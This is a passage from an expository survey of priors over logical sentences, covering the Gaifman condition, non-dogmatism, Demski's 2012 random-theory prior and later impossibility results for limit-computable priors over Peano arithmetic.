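Some philosophers object to conditions about infinite limits because experience is always finite. Hutter and colleagues reply that it is usually easier to prove a result about the limit first and improve on it afterwards. They add that thinking about the limit helps in choosing a prior for finite use, and they illustrate this with their treatment of ravens.

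### Learning a single law

Let Cₙ be the sentence φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₙ), which states that the first n named things are φ. The law ∀x φ(x) implies Cₙ, so

P(law | Cₙ) = P(law) / P(Cₙ)

As n grows, P(Cₙ) falls towards a limit L that is at least P(law). If P(law) is positive, the ratio tends to P(law)/L, which is 1 exactly when L = P(law). If P(law) is 0, the ratio is 0 whenever it is defined. The reasoner's probability for the law therefore tends to 1 as confirming instances accumulate if and only if the law has a positive prior and the Gaifman condition holds for it.

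Suppose a prior treats the colour of each raven as the toss of a fair coin. Any n ravens are all black with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so after n black ravens the next one is black with probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾/2⁻ⁿ = 1/2. The law that all ravens are black has probability 0. A reasoner with this prior is certain from the start that some raven is not black, and remains certain after seeing a million black ravens.

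Spreading probability evenly over the sentences without quantifiers also determines the probabilities of the sentences with quantifiers. Coin tosses are therefore less neutral than they look, even though they give all colour sequences of the same length the same probability. Hutter and colleagues conclude that a prior has to take quantified sentences into account from the beginning, even if its user only wants to predict the next raven.

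For one law, the repair is simple. Give probability 1/6 to "all ravens are black", and let coin tosses govern the remaining 5/6. After n black ravens, the probability of the law is

(1/6) / (1/6 + 5/6 × 2⁻ⁿ) = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 5)

| Black ravens seen | Probability of the law | Next raven black | Next raven black, coin tosses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.583 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.643 | 0.5 |
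| 3 | 0.615 | 0.808 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.865 | 0.932 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.5 |

Observing ten black ravens raises the probability of the law that all ravens are black from one sixth to 1024/1029, or about 0.995. But if the ravens instead alternate between black and white, the first white one refutes the law, and the reasoner then assigns probability 1/2 to each later raven being black. To learn the alternating pattern, the reasoner would need a prior that also gives that pattern some probability, and the same is true of every other law that the language can express.

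### Learning every law

Here, a reasoner can learn a law if the law's probability tends to 1 as the reasoner conditions on more and more of the law's instances. The central theorem of Hutter and colleagues states that a reasoner with prior P can learn every universal law that has a nameable model if and only if P satisfies the Gaifman condition and is non-dogmatic, meaning that it gives positive probability to every sentence with a nameable model.

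One direction follows directly from the result for a single law. If P is non-dogmatic, every law with a nameable model has a positive prior, and the Gaifman condition meets that result's remaining requirement.

For the other direction, suppose that the reasoner can learn every law with a nameable model. Any sentence ψ is equivalent to the law "for all x, ψ and x = x". If ψ has a nameable model, the reasoner can therefore learn this law, so P(ψ) must be positive. Hence P is non-dogmatic. The single-law result also shows that the Gaifman condition holds for every law with a nameable model.

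It remains to prove the Gaifman condition for laws that have no nameable model. Let ∀x φ(x) be such a law, and take any nameable model of the language. The law is false there, so some named object t is a counterexample. Write χ for ¬φ(t), and consider the weaker law

∀x (φ(x) ∨ χ)

This law is true in the chosen model because χ is true there. It therefore has a nameable model, and the Gaifman condition holds for it:

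P(∀x (φ(x) ∨ χ)) = lim P((φ(t₁) ∨ χ) ∧ … ∧ (φ(tₙ) ∨ χ))

Since χ does not mention x, the sentence on the left is equivalent to "∀x φ(x), or χ". These two alternatives exclude each other, because the law implies φ(t). The left side is therefore P(∀x φ(x)) + P(χ). In the same way, the sentence on the right is equivalent to "Cₙ, or χ". Once n is large enough for t to be among t₁, …, tₙ, these alternatives also exclude each other, and the probability is P(Cₙ) + P(χ). Subtracting P(χ) from both sides leaves

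P(∀x φ(x)) = lim P(Cₙ)

which is the Gaifman condition for the original law.

The theorem puts no limit on how long the reasoner takes to learn. The law reaches a probability of 0.99 only when the prior probability of "the first n things are φ, but a later one is not" has fallen to 1/99 of the law's prior. In the mixture with coin tosses, this takes nine ravens. Other priors that meet both conditions may need a billion.

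### Constructing such a prior

Priors that meet both conditions exist, and Hutter and colleagues construct one in a few lines:

1. List all the sentences that have a nameable model as χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, … This is possible because the language has only countably many sentences.
2. For each χᵢ, choose one nameable model Mᵢ in which it is true.
3. Give Mᵢ the probability 1/(i(i + 1)). If the same model comes up more than once, add its shares together.
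4. Let P(φ) be the total probability of the chosen models in which φ is true.

The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Each equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so the first m add up to 1 − 1/(m + 1), and all of them add up to 1. P is coherent because it is an average over models. It satisfies the Gaifman condition because all the models are nameable, and it is non-dogmatic because P(χᵢ) is at least 1/(i(i + 1)).

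Suppose that the list begins with these four sentences about ravens:

| i | χᵢ | Model chosen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raven 1 is black | Only raven 1 is black | 1/2 |
| 2 | All ravens are black | All ravens are black | 1/6 |
| 3 | Raven 2 is not black | No raven is black | 1/12 |
| 4 | Exactly the even-numbered ravens are black | The same | 1/20 |

All the later models together have probability 1/5. If raven 1 is black, the reasoner drops the models chosen for χ₃ and χ₄. If raven 2 is also black, it drops the model chosen for χ₁. "All ravens are black" then has a probability of at least (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/5), or 5/11. Some of the later models contain a raven that is not black, but the reasoner drops each of these when it finds that the raven is black. The total probability of the remaining models with such a raven therefore tends to 0, and the probability that all ravens are black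 tends to 1.

The early values depend heavily on arbitrary choices. If we had represented χ₁ by a model in which all ravens are black, the prior probability of the law would have been at least 2/3 instead of at least 1/6. If the law had been in 1,000th place and no earlier model had satisfied it, its guaranteed share would have been about one in a million. Hutter and colleagues call priors of this kind good "at least asymptotically", but the two conditions barely constrain beliefs after ten observations.

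Any other construction of a non-dogmatic prior would also require a choice of weights. Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther prove that every such prior is a weighted average of probability assignments, one for each χᵢ, in which the i-th assignment gives χᵢ probability 1.

### Adding what the reasoner already knows

The first goal was for the probabilities to agree with what the reasoner already knows. Suppose the reasoner starts from a prior ξ and then must give certain sentences specific values, such as 0.9 for "the next raven is black". Usually many coherent assignments have those values. Hutter and colleagues choose the one closest to ξ, as measured by relative entropy.

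With n sentences there are up to 2ⁿ combinations ψ of "true" and "false". Over these combinations, the relative entropy of P with respect to ξ is

Σ P(ψ) log (P(ψ)/ξ(ψ))

and over all sentences it is the limit of this sum as the list of sentences grows. It is 0 when P and ξ are the same and positive otherwise. The assignment that minimises it changes the total weight of each combination of the given sentences as little as the new values allow, and leaves the proportions within each combination as they were in ξ.

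For example, let ξ give the four combinations of two sentences p and q the weights 0.4 (both true), 0.3 (only p), 0.2 (only q) and 0.1 (neither). The probability of q is 0.6. If the reasoner has to raise it to 0.9, the two weights with q true grow by a factor of 1.5, to 0.6 and 0.3, and the two with q false shrink by a factor of 4, to 0.075 and 0.025. The probability of p falls from 0.7 to 0.675. If the new value for q is 1, the weights with q false become 0 and the rule becomes ordinary conditioning.

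The posterior satisfies the Gaifman condition if ξ does. It can be dogmatic, which Hutter et al. consider acceptable because evidence may properly reduce a sentence's probability to 0.

Some assignments of probabilities to sentences have no coherent extension. To test an assignment to n sentences, one looks for non-negative weights on the 2ⁿ combinations of truth values. The weights must sum to 1 and be 0 on every impossible combination, and the weights of the combinations in which a sentence is true must sum to its assigned probability. For 30 sentences, that means more than a billion unknowns. Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther identify an easier case, in which, for any two sentences, either they exclude each other or one implies the other, as with "it is a bird", "it is a raven" and "it is a fish". A coherent extension then exists if the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences never add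 up to more than that of a sentence they all imply, and equal it when they cover every way that sentence can be true.

Hutter and colleagues apply the method to the Monty Hall problem, where they stress that the choice of prior is very important. A player picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the player may then switch. The prior has to treat the doors symmetrically and make the player's first choice independent of the prize's location, and neither the Gaifman condition nor non-dogmatism guarantees this.

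The prior also has to describe the host correctly. Suppose it treats the host's door as a third random choice, and the reasoner then conditions on the rule that the host avoids both the prize and the player's door. Twelve equally likely arrangements remain, and the player's first choice is right in six of them, so switching wins only half the time. The usual answer of two thirds requires each pairing of prize door and first choice to stay equally likely under the rule. Hutter and colleagues give the pairings equal weight and conclude that the player should switch.

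### The conflict with strong non-dogmatism

Strongly non-dogmatic priors, which give positive probability to every consistent sentence, also exist. The construction is the same, except that the list contains all consistent sentences and the chosen models can be of any kind. A reasoner might prefer such a prior, since it seems wrong to give probability 0 to a sentence that nobody could refute. But strong non-dogmatism can conflict with the Gaifman condition.

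Hutter and colleagues give the example of a language with one name, a, and one predicate, F. The sentence "there is an x such that a is F and x is not F" is consistent, because it is true in a world with two objects of which only a is F. Strong non-dogmatism therefore requires it to have positive probability. The Gaifman condition, however, requires its probability to equal the limit over named instances, which is 0 because the only instance is "a is F and a is not F".

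Adding a second name, b, resolves this example, since b can name the object that is not F. A new name helps less in arithmetic. If PA is consistent, then PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is also consistent, but all its models are non-standard, with an unnamed element serving as the code for a contradiction.

PA has infinitely many axioms, so no single sentence states them all. But finitely many of them, joined into one sentence A, are enough to prove for each particular number that it does not code a contradiction. The sentence "A, and PA is inconsistent" is consistent, so strong non-dogmatism requires it to have positive probability. Under the Gaifman condition, its probability is the limit, as n grows, of the probabilities of "A, and one of the numbers 0 to n codes a contradiction". A refutes each of these sentences, so they all have probability 0, and the limit is 0.

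We could add a name c for the supposed code. But the Gaifman condition would then apply to a list of names that includes c, and the reasoner could learn nothing decisive about c by checking 0, 1, 2 and so on. Hutter and colleagues met this problem with the phrase "the one thing that", which some versions of higher-order logic include as a symbol. In their model with a single unnamed number that is not black, "the one thing that is not black" becomes a name for that number, and adding or subtracting 1 repeatedly then names all the other extra numbers. Observing the ordinary numbers would no longer be enough to confirm a law about them. Hutter and colleagues found no way around this and left the symbol out of their logic.

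The best reason for keeping the Gaifman condition is that mathematicians mean the ordinary numbers when they talk about numbers. If PA is consistent, then "PA is inconsistent" is false of the ordinary numbers, and a reasoner who gives it positive probability allows for a different interpretation of the word "number". Such a reasoner is also no longer guaranteed to learn laws from their instances.

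The Gaifman condition has a serious drawback in pure arithmetic, because it leaves no room for uncertainty. Once a reasoner accepts A, every arithmetical sentence without quantifiers has probability 0 or 1, because A settles it by calculation. The probabilities of all other arithmetical sentences are limits of these, so they must also be 0 or 1. The reasoner therefore gives probability 1 to everything that is true of the ordinary numbers, as Gaifman and Snir's framework did from the start. The learning theorem is still useful for ravens, whose colours the axioms leave open, but not for Goldbach's conjecture, which already has probability 0 or 1.

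Strong non-dogmatism allows uncertainty about sentences that PA cannot decide. No set of first-order axioms excludes all non-standard models, so a reasoner who relies on what PA proves has no grounds for ruling out "PA is inconsistent" and can give "PA is consistent" a probability between 0 and 1. Accepting a new axiom that implies that PA is consistent will change that probability. Checking numbers one at a time for a proof of a contradiction will not, because each instance already has probability 1.

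For representing uncertainty about mathematics, then, strong non-dogmatism is the more useful condition, even though it gives up the learning theorem. It is also less computationally demanding. A program can guess whether a sentence is consistent and correct itself at most once, because consistency is a Π1 question. Determining whether a sentence has a nameable model is much harder, and later work proved that no program can approach a prior that is both Gaifman and non-dogmatic, even in the limit.

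### What the construction leaves uncomputed

Hutter and colleagues do not claim that anyone could run their construction. Running it would require knowing which sentences have a nameable model, choosing a model for each of them, and knowing which other sentences are true in that model. No program can decide these questions in general.

Hutter et al. also give a second construction that avoids choosing models. It goes through the sentences one at a time and divides the probability of each combination of earlier answers between "true" and "false". When it reaches a law ∀x φ(x), it immediately picks a named counterexample on the branch where the law is false, such as "raven 7 is not black", and gives it all of that branch's probability. Every false law therefore fails for some named object, as the Gaifman condition requires. But the resulting prior is dogmatic, because on that branch it gives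 probability 0 to raven 7 being black and only raven 12 not being black. To correct this, they take a weighted average of infinitely many such priors, one for each sentence with a nameable model, each starting with that sentence as certain.

The second construction requires knowing only whether particular combinations of sentences have a nameable model, which is still undecidable. If some method did supply the answers, a reasoner could calculate the probability of any one sentence to any chosen accuracy in a finite number of steps. With shares of 1/(i(i + 1)), for example, the priors after the 99th contribute at most 0.01 to the average. Hutter et al. warn that a reasoner who later wants more accuracy should extend the existing calculation rather than start again. Each restart may involve different arbitrary choices, and the successive answers may then approach the wrong limit or none at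 all.

They also describe, step by step, an agent that records observations, notices that every raven so far has been black and computes how strongly to believe that all ravens are black. They call this agent fictitious because many of its operations are incomputable, and they say that approximating them is an open problem. In a 2015 blog post, *Unifying Logic and Probability for Learning*, one of the four authors says that Gaifman solved the foundational problem in 1964 and that the remaining work is computational. The same author asks everyone who designs a tractable probabilistic logic to explain how their system approximates Gaifman's theory.

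## Demski's prior over random theories, 2012

Building a complete theory from a fixed list of sentences gives a limit-computable prior over PA, but every sentence gets probability 0 or 1, and which one may depend on the list's order. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Abram Demski made the order random. The probability of a sentence is then the chance that the resulting theory contains it.

### Building a random theory

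Demski draws sentences from a simple grammar that writes them piece by piece, choosing at each step among "and", "not", "for all", equality and so on with fixed probabilities. The language has endlessly many numbered symbols, so the grammar also has to write numbers. At each point it picks one of the ten digits or stops, each with probability 1/11. Any sentence can come up on any draw, but long ones come up less often. The theory grows as follows:

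1. Start with the empty set, or with axioms that the reasoner already accepts, such as those of PA.
2. Draw a sentence from the grammar.
3. Discard the sentence if it contradicts those already in the set, and otherwise add it.
4. Return to step 2, and continue forever.

P(φ) is the probability that the process adds φ at some point.

Suppose that each draw produces A with probability 1/2, ¬A with probability 1/4, and otherwise a sentence that has nothing to do with A. Whichever of A and ¬A comes up first shuts out the other. Let p be the probability that A comes first. Half the time A comes up on the first draw, and a quarter of the time the first draw is irrelevant and the race starts again, so

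p = 1/2 + p/4

and p = 2/3.

A sentence also gains probability from other sentences that imply it. If the remaining quarter belongs to a sentence B that implies A, then drawing B also rules out ¬A, and the probability of A rises to 3/4. A long sentence can therefore be very probable even though the grammar would almost never produce it early.

The value is 2/3 only because the grammar produces A twice as often as ¬A. In Demski's grammar, a negation always needs an extra symbol, so any single draw is more likely to produce A than ¬A, whatever A is about.

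### Coherence and positive probabilities

With probability 1, both φ and ¬φ come up infinitely often. If the set at some stage refutes φ, then ¬φ follows from the set and can never contradict it, so the process adds ¬φ the next time it comes up. If the set never refutes φ, the process adds φ the first time it comes up. The finished theory therefore contains one of the two. It cannot contain both, because the process would have added both by some finite stage, and the set is consistent at every finite stage.

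The random process produces a complete consistent theory, and P(φ) is the probability that this theory contains φ. Gaifman's representation theorem implies that P is coherent with respect to the starting axioms. Demski proves this directly by checking each rule of probability.

P is also strongly non-dogmatic. A consistent sentence is accepted if it is drawn first, because there is nothing yet for it to contradict, so its probability is at least its chance of being picked on a single draw. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts this bound at 2⁻ˡ for a sentence of length l. If the process starts from PA, the same reasoning applies to every sentence that PA does not refute. "PA is consistent" then gets a probability strictly between 0 and 1, provided that PA is consistent.

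### Approximating the prior with a theorem prover

No program can carry out step 3 exactly, because no program can tell in general whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski replaces the exact test with a theorem prover that has a time limit. To estimate P(A), the program takes a series of samples. In sample number t it does the following:

1. Start again from the original set.
2. Draw a sentence and add it to the set.
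3. Search for a contradiction for t steps, and withdraw the new sentence if the search finds one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set contains A or ¬A, and record which.

The estimate is the share of samples that ended with A. Early samples often contain contradictions that the prover had no time to find, but their effect on the estimate shrinks as samples accumulate. Finitely many sequences of draws cover 99% of cases. Each contradiction in these sequences has a finite proof, so once t is large enough for the prover to find all these proofs, at most 1% of new samples contain a contradiction it missed. The same argument works for any percentage below 100%, so the estimate tends to P(A).

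The estimates can fall as well as rise, as Demski had noticed three years earlier in a mailing-list post (Demski (2009), in *prior over assertions*). A program that approximates Solomonoff's prior only adds weight to an outcome, each time it finds another program that prints it. But a thousand steps of deduction may show that a set of axioms implies a sentence, and a million may show that the set is contradictory. The approximation then first counts the set in favour of the sentence and later takes that weight away. The estimates still settle, though Demski at first feared they might not, because the approximation adds and removes each set's weight at most once, and the total weight of all but finitely many sets can be made as small as we like.

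P is coherent over PA, so it gives every theorem probability 1 from the start. Only its approximations can represent uncertainty about an unfinished deduction. Demski borrows from Gaifman the example of Marin Mersenne, who wrongly believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. A program whose prover has too little time to find the factors treats the claim that this number is prime like a sentence that PA cannot decide. When the proof of a general law is too long to find, Demski expects the law's estimated probability to tend to rise as the program verifies instances, but adds that making this precise would require further assumptions about the approximation.

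These early estimates are not very informed. For the twin prime conjecture, they depend on how readily the grammar produces the conjecture, its negation, and any other sentences the prover can quickly connect to either. The Hardy-Littlewood estimate, which is the main reason for believing the conjecture, would affect them only if someone first expressed it as sentences to condition on.

### Comparison with Solomonoff's prior

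Demski motivates the construction by describing two problems with applying Solomonoff's prior directly to logic. To apply it, we would number all the sentences, let the nth bit of a sequence be 1 if the nth sentence is true, and condition on the bits for the sentences we accept. The first problem is that Solomonoff's prior treats the bits as an arbitrary sequence, so it may still give ¬A a positive probability after we accept A. The second is that its programs must print their bits in order, while a theorem prover may prove sentence 500 long before sentence 3.

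To remove the second difficulty, we can let programs print pairs of a position and a bit in any order. A program may then print 1 for position 40 and later print 0 for it. To handle such a conflict, Demski considers keeping the earliest bit, throwing out the whole program, or keeping the latest bit. Keeping the latest bit allows the most patterns, but no program can approximate the resulting prior.

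Demski conjectures that the logical prior is roughly equivalent to the prior that throws out programs that print conflicting bits. To compare them, we use a constant for an unknown bit sequence and two function symbols for putting a 0 or a 1 in front of a sequence, so that "the sequence begins 0011" becomes a logical sentence with a probability. In one direction, a program can read random bits as axioms and print every bit that follows from them. If the axioms are contradictory, the program eventually prints conflicting bits and is thrown out. In the other direction, first-order logic can describe any computation.

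The equivalence is only rough because a sentence that describes a program may be several times as long as the program. Demski therefore expects a bound of the form

P₁(x) > α · P₂(x)^β

for all x, with positive constants α and β, where P₁ is the logical prior and P₂ the prior over programs. If β is 3, for example, a hypothesis with probability 2⁻²⁰ under P₂ could have a probability of about 2⁻⁶⁰ under P₁, and a reasoner who used P₁ would need about three times as much evidence to accept it. Solomonoff's own prior satisfies a stronger bound, in which it falls below any computable prior by at most a constant factor. Demski gives an outline of the argument but no proof.

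### Learning from instances

A strongly non-dogmatic prior over PA has to violate the Gaifman condition. Demski acknowledges that, as a result, seeing more and more instances of a law need not bring its probability to 1. The clearest example is "PA is consistent", which has probability below 1 even though all its instances already have probability 1.

The probability of a law such as "all ravens are black" also stays below 1, however many black ravens are observed. Consider the sentence "some raven is not black, and the number of every such raven codes a proof of a contradiction from PA". If PA is consistent, it does not refute this sentence, so the sentence has a positive probability. Yet together with PA it implies that raven 0 is black, that raven 1 is black, and so on, so no observation of a numbered raven can count against it. Suppose that "all ravens are black" has a prior probability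 of 0.01, and that the theories in which only unnamed ravens are not black have a total prior probability of 0.0001. As black ravens accumulate, the probability of the law tends to 0.01/0.0101, or about 0.99.

As a reasoner with Demski's prior sees more black ravens and no others, it becomes practically certain that the next raven is black, but it remains slightly unsure that all ravens are. The probability that the first n ravens are all black falls towards a limit that is at least 0.01. Since the limit is positive, the ratio of each of these probabilities to the one before it tends to 1, and this ratio is the probability that the next raven is black given that all the earlier ones were. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* says that Demski's prior, like most proposals of the time, can learn rules such as "P(x) is true for all odd x", which is correct as far as predictions are concerned.

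Hahn describes an objection, raised by Paul Christiano at the workshop, that the prior also mishandles statistical regularities. Suppose the axioms don't constrain a predicate F, and we condition on the sentence that exactly 90% of F(1), F(2), …, F(10¹⁰⁰) are true. With no other information, each instance should have a probability of about 0.9. Hahn assumes that the process is equally likely to draw a sentence and its negation. Under that assumption, it settles the instances in the order they come up, each with an even chance of being true, until 10⁹⁹ of them are false. That happens after about 2 × 10⁹⁹ instances, and all the rest must be true.

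The average is still 0.9, since a fifth of the instances get about 1/2 and the others get 1. But sentences with short descriptions come up first, so F(1) gets a probability of about 1/2, and so does F(c) for any enormous number c that a short formula defines. In effect, the prior treats easily described cases as exceptions to the general trend, for no reason connected with F.

### Drawing programs instead of sentences

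*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version that Demski worked on with Benja Fallenstein and another colleague. This version draws random programs that print finite or infinite lists of sentences, and accepts a list only if the whole list is consistent with what it has already accepted. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the main gain is that certain infinite lists, such as the axioms of PA, get a positive probability. This matches a requirement, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) traces back to Demski, that every consistent theory whose sentences a program can list should have a positive probability.

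A program can approach this version too, but only slowly. At stage t, the approximation in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* searches for contradictions for 2^2^...^2 steps, a tower of t twos. That is 65,536 steps at t = 4 and a number of steps with 19,729 digits at t = 5.

*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version cannot learn the bias of a coin. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and the reasoner conditions on one toss after another. Programs that predict every toss lose weight whenever they are wrong. After 100 tosses, even a well-balanced collection of them keeps only about 2⁻⁸⁸ of its original weight. Other programs print nothing about the first 100 tosses and start predicting at toss 101. Their weight is reduced only by the few extra bits needed to specify the number 101. They soon outweigh the programs that predicted the earlier tosses, and nothing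 makes their predictions match the coin's bias.

Solomonoff's prior avoids this problem because its programs must print every bit in order and so cannot skip the early tosses. The author admits that the argument does not rule out that programs predicting some of the tosses could help the reasoner avoid the problem, but considers this very unlikely. The author also thinks that a similar argument would apply to the original 2012 prior.

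### What a limit-computable prior is worth

Estimates from the approximation to Demski's prior can rise or fall over time, so they don't give a lower bound on the true value. If a sentence has an estimated probability of 0.7 after a year of running, the prover may still find a contradiction the next day that removes most of the support for the sentence.

Mercier and colleagues consider this fatal. They construct limit-computable priors over PA by averaging finitely many complete theories that start from different observations, but reject them because no one knows at any finite stage how far the current estimate is from the limit, or on which side of it. For finite beings, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile", and such a prior is as useless as one that no formula of arithmetic defines. They also prove that no coherent prior over PA avoids this problem.

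To learn, a reasoner needs conditional probabilities, which are ratios of prior probabilities. If a program's guesses approach both the numerator and the denominator, and the denominator is positive, then the ratios of the guesses approach the conditional probability. So if a prior is computable in the limit, its conditional probabilities are too.

Methods that are right only in the limit have a respectable defence, which Mercier and colleagues state fairly. They think Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead is too quick, because much of statistics relies on results about what happens as the sample grows without end, and scientists apply those results to finite samples every day. But they point out that statisticians also know something about the rate of convergence. After 10,000 tosses of a coin, for example, the observed frequency of heads is within 0.01 of the true probability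 in about 95% of cases. They add that sensible scientists trust a limit result on finite data only if the rate is reasonable, and that limit-computable priors have no comparable guarantee.

No program can compute, for every sentence and desired accuracy, how long the approximation to Demski's prior must run. If one could, running the approximation for that long would give every probability to any desired accuracy. The prior would then be computable, but no coherent prior over PA is. A limit-computable prior can still define what a reasoner is aiming at, but it doesn't give the reasoner a way to determine how accurate its current estimate is.

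Neth (2022) raises a different difficulty for approximations in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, arguing that two usual defences of Solomonoff's prior are incompatible. The first responds to the complaint that the prior depends on the choice of a universal programming language, which determines, for example, whether an endless run of 0s has a shorter program than ten 0s followed by 1s. The usual reply is that the choice does not matter in the long run, because any two versions of the prior almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. The second responds to the complaint that the prior is not computable by saying that people can use a computable approximation.

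By Putnam's argument, two computable approximations p and q each give probability 0 to some computable sequence, but not necessarily to the same one. If p gives a positive probability to an event that q rules out, the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins no longer guarantees that they will agree. Neth adds a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which implies that p then gives a positive probability to the two becoming polarised, meaning that the largest difference between their conditional probabilities tends to 1 as both learn the same data.

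Neth shows how this can happen with two simple priors. One treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and the other is certain that all the bits are 0. After a million 0s, the first still gives probability 0 to "every later bit is 0", and the second still gives it probability 1. Neither is a serious approximation to Solomonoff's prior, and Neth claims only that agreement is not guaranteed, not that sensible approximations will diverge. One could require acceptable approximations to assign probability 0 to exactly the same events, but they would then all miss some of the same computable patterns, and Solomonoff's prior was attractive because it misses none.

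A defender might say that the approximations are only tools for calculating and that the reasoner's real probabilities are those of the uncomputable prior. Neth doubts that any physical reasoner can have such a prior, since it could represent and act on only a computable one.

The dilemma only partly applies to Demski's prior. Two correct approximations of it, given the same grammar and the same sentence, must approach the same number as their running time grows. The disagreement Neth describes arises when people stop the calculation and then keep collecting data. Stopped approximations of Demski's prior can also disagree, and over PA they are incoherent as well, because a program can compute them. The choice of grammar matters for Demski's prior as the choice of programming language does for Solomonoff's. The grammar in the small example gave A a probability of 2/3, and one that produced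 A and ¬A equally often would have given it 1/2.

Neth accepts that none of this should surprise people who think a prior partly expresses personal assumptions, and aims the dilemma at those who think a single prior is right for everyone.

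## Proofs that the requirements conflict, 2013 to 2026

If PA is consistent, Demski's prior gives "PA is consistent" a probability below 1, and it does the same for every other true Π1 sentence that PA cannot prove. At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that a limit-computable prior that gives all true Π1 sentences probability 1, and also has "some plausible coherence properties", must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences. They wrote that it seems reasonable for a rational agent who sees more and more examples of a true Π1 sentence to approach certainty that it is true. MIRI released their report in December 2014, and MIRI's *New report* reprints the abstract.

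The examples here are calculations, and a coherent prior over PA gives their results probability 1 from the start. The agent's growing confidence therefore has to appear in the successive estimates of the program that approximates the prior.

### A true sentence with probability 0

Suppose a program outputs guesses P₁(φ), P₂(φ), P₃(φ), … that converge to P(φ) for every sentence φ, and that P(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence. To find a true sentence that P gets wrong, we use Gödel's method to construct one that refers to the guesses made about itself. Every sentence has a code number, and the language of arithmetic can describe what the guessing program does with that number. For any expressible property of a series of guesses, there is a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "the guesses for S have this property".

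Let S be equivalent to "for every stage there is a later stage at which the guess at S is below 0.01". This is a Π2 sentence, and we can show that it is true:

1. Suppose S is false. Then there is a stage m after which no guess at S is below 0.01.
2. Let R be the sentence "no guess at S after stage m is below 0.01". R is a Π1 sentence because a program can check each later guess. Since R is true, P(R) = 1.
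3. PA proves that R and S exclude each other, so P(S) = 0.
4. The guesses at S therefore converge to 0, so they eventually stay below 0.01. This contradicts R.

So S is true, and the guesses at S fall below 0.01 infinitely often. Since they also converge, P(S) is at most 0.01.

The threshold can be any positive fraction. A threshold of 1/10^100 takes only a few more symbols to write than 0.01, so short sentences can have arbitrarily low probabilities, as stated in the abstract. To get a probability of exactly 0, let S state that for every k and every stage there is a later stage at which the guess at S is below 1/k. If this S is false, then for some k and some stage m, the guess at S is at least 1/k at every stage after m. This is a true Π1 sentence that rules out S, and the argument continues as before. The guesses therefore fall below every positive bound infinitely often, so their limit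 is 0.

The version with a fixed threshold still reaches a contradiction if P gives every true Π1 sentence a probability above 0.99, rather than exactly 1, because P(S) is still below 0.01 in step 3. The version that yields 0 requires certainty, because we don't know in advance how small 1/k will be.

S is about one particular guessing program, so the proof doesn't imply that the program would give a low probability to a familiar Π2 sentence such as the twin prime conjecture. The proof does rule out a limit-computable prior that gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence and a positive probability to every true Π2 sentence. The only coherence rule it uses is that a sentence has probability 0 if it is incompatible with a sentence that has probability 1.

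### The Gaifman condition over PA

If a prior is coherent over PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition, it gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, since each finite conjunction of the sentence's instances is a theorem of PA and so has probability 1. Mercier and colleagues prove that such a prior also gives probability 1 to every other sentence that is true in the standard model, and 0 to every sentence that is false in it.

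The proof is by induction on the number of unbounded quantifiers. PA proves every true sentence whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds and refutes every false one, so P gives the true ones probability 1 and the false ones probability 0. Now suppose P does the same for every instance of ψ(x). If "there is an x such that ψ(x)" is true, some instance has probability 1, so the whole sentence does too. If it is false, every instance has probability 0, so every finite disjunction of instances also has probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition the whole sentence does too. The "for all" case follows by negation. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with its quantifiers at the front, so repeating these steps covers them all.

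Mercier et al. start their induction one step above the bounded sentences, with sentences that begin with "there is" followed by a mechanical check, and say that PA settles these. PA proves the true ones, but if it is consistent, it cannot refute some of the false ones, such as "PA is inconsistent". Those also need the Gaifman condition, so the proof should begin with the bounded sentences.

The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that for every n there is a twin pair larger than n. For n = 1,000, PA proves this because 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime. If there is a larger pair for every n, each of these claims has probability 1, as does each finite conjunction of them, and so the conjecture has probability 1. If instead there is a last pair, with smaller member n, PA refutes "there is a twin pair between n and m" for every m. The claim that some larger pair exists then has probability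 0, and so does the conjecture, which implies it. P gives the conjecture the correct probability in either case, but no program can compute P.

No formula of arithmetic can define this P either. If one did, another formula would define the set of sentences with probability 1, which are exactly the true sentences. Gödel's method would then provide a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true, which is the contradiction behind Tarski's theorem. Gaifman and Snir (1982) stated essentially the same result for their own framework without proof, and Mercier and colleagues prove it by the same argument.

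Adding predicates for ravens doesn't avoid the result. It still applies to the purely arithmetical sentences of the larger language, and a formula that defined P for the whole language would also define P for those sentences.

Coherence in Gaifman and Snir's sense already implies the Gaifman condition, so deleting the condition from their framework changes nothing. Mercier and colleagues therefore define coherence by what Peano arithmetic proves, a definition that allows models with unnamed elements.

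### Why no program can approach the prior of Hutter and colleagues

Hutter and colleagues don't assume the axioms of PA. Their prior gives the axioms probabilities like any other sentences, so the result about coherent priors over PA does not apply to it directly. But we can condition on a few of the axioms. Consider their prior for the first-order language of arithmetic, and let A be the conjunction of PA's two axioms about successors and its four rules for sums and products:

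- x + 0 = x
- x + (the successor of y) = the successor of (x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × (the successor of y) = (x × y) + x

A is a single sentence. It is true in the standard model, which is nameable, so a non-dogmatic prior must give A a positive probability. Suppose that P(A) = 0.001. We can then condition on A, and the conditional probabilities are still coherent. They also satisfy the Gaifman condition, because applying it to "A and φ(x)" gives

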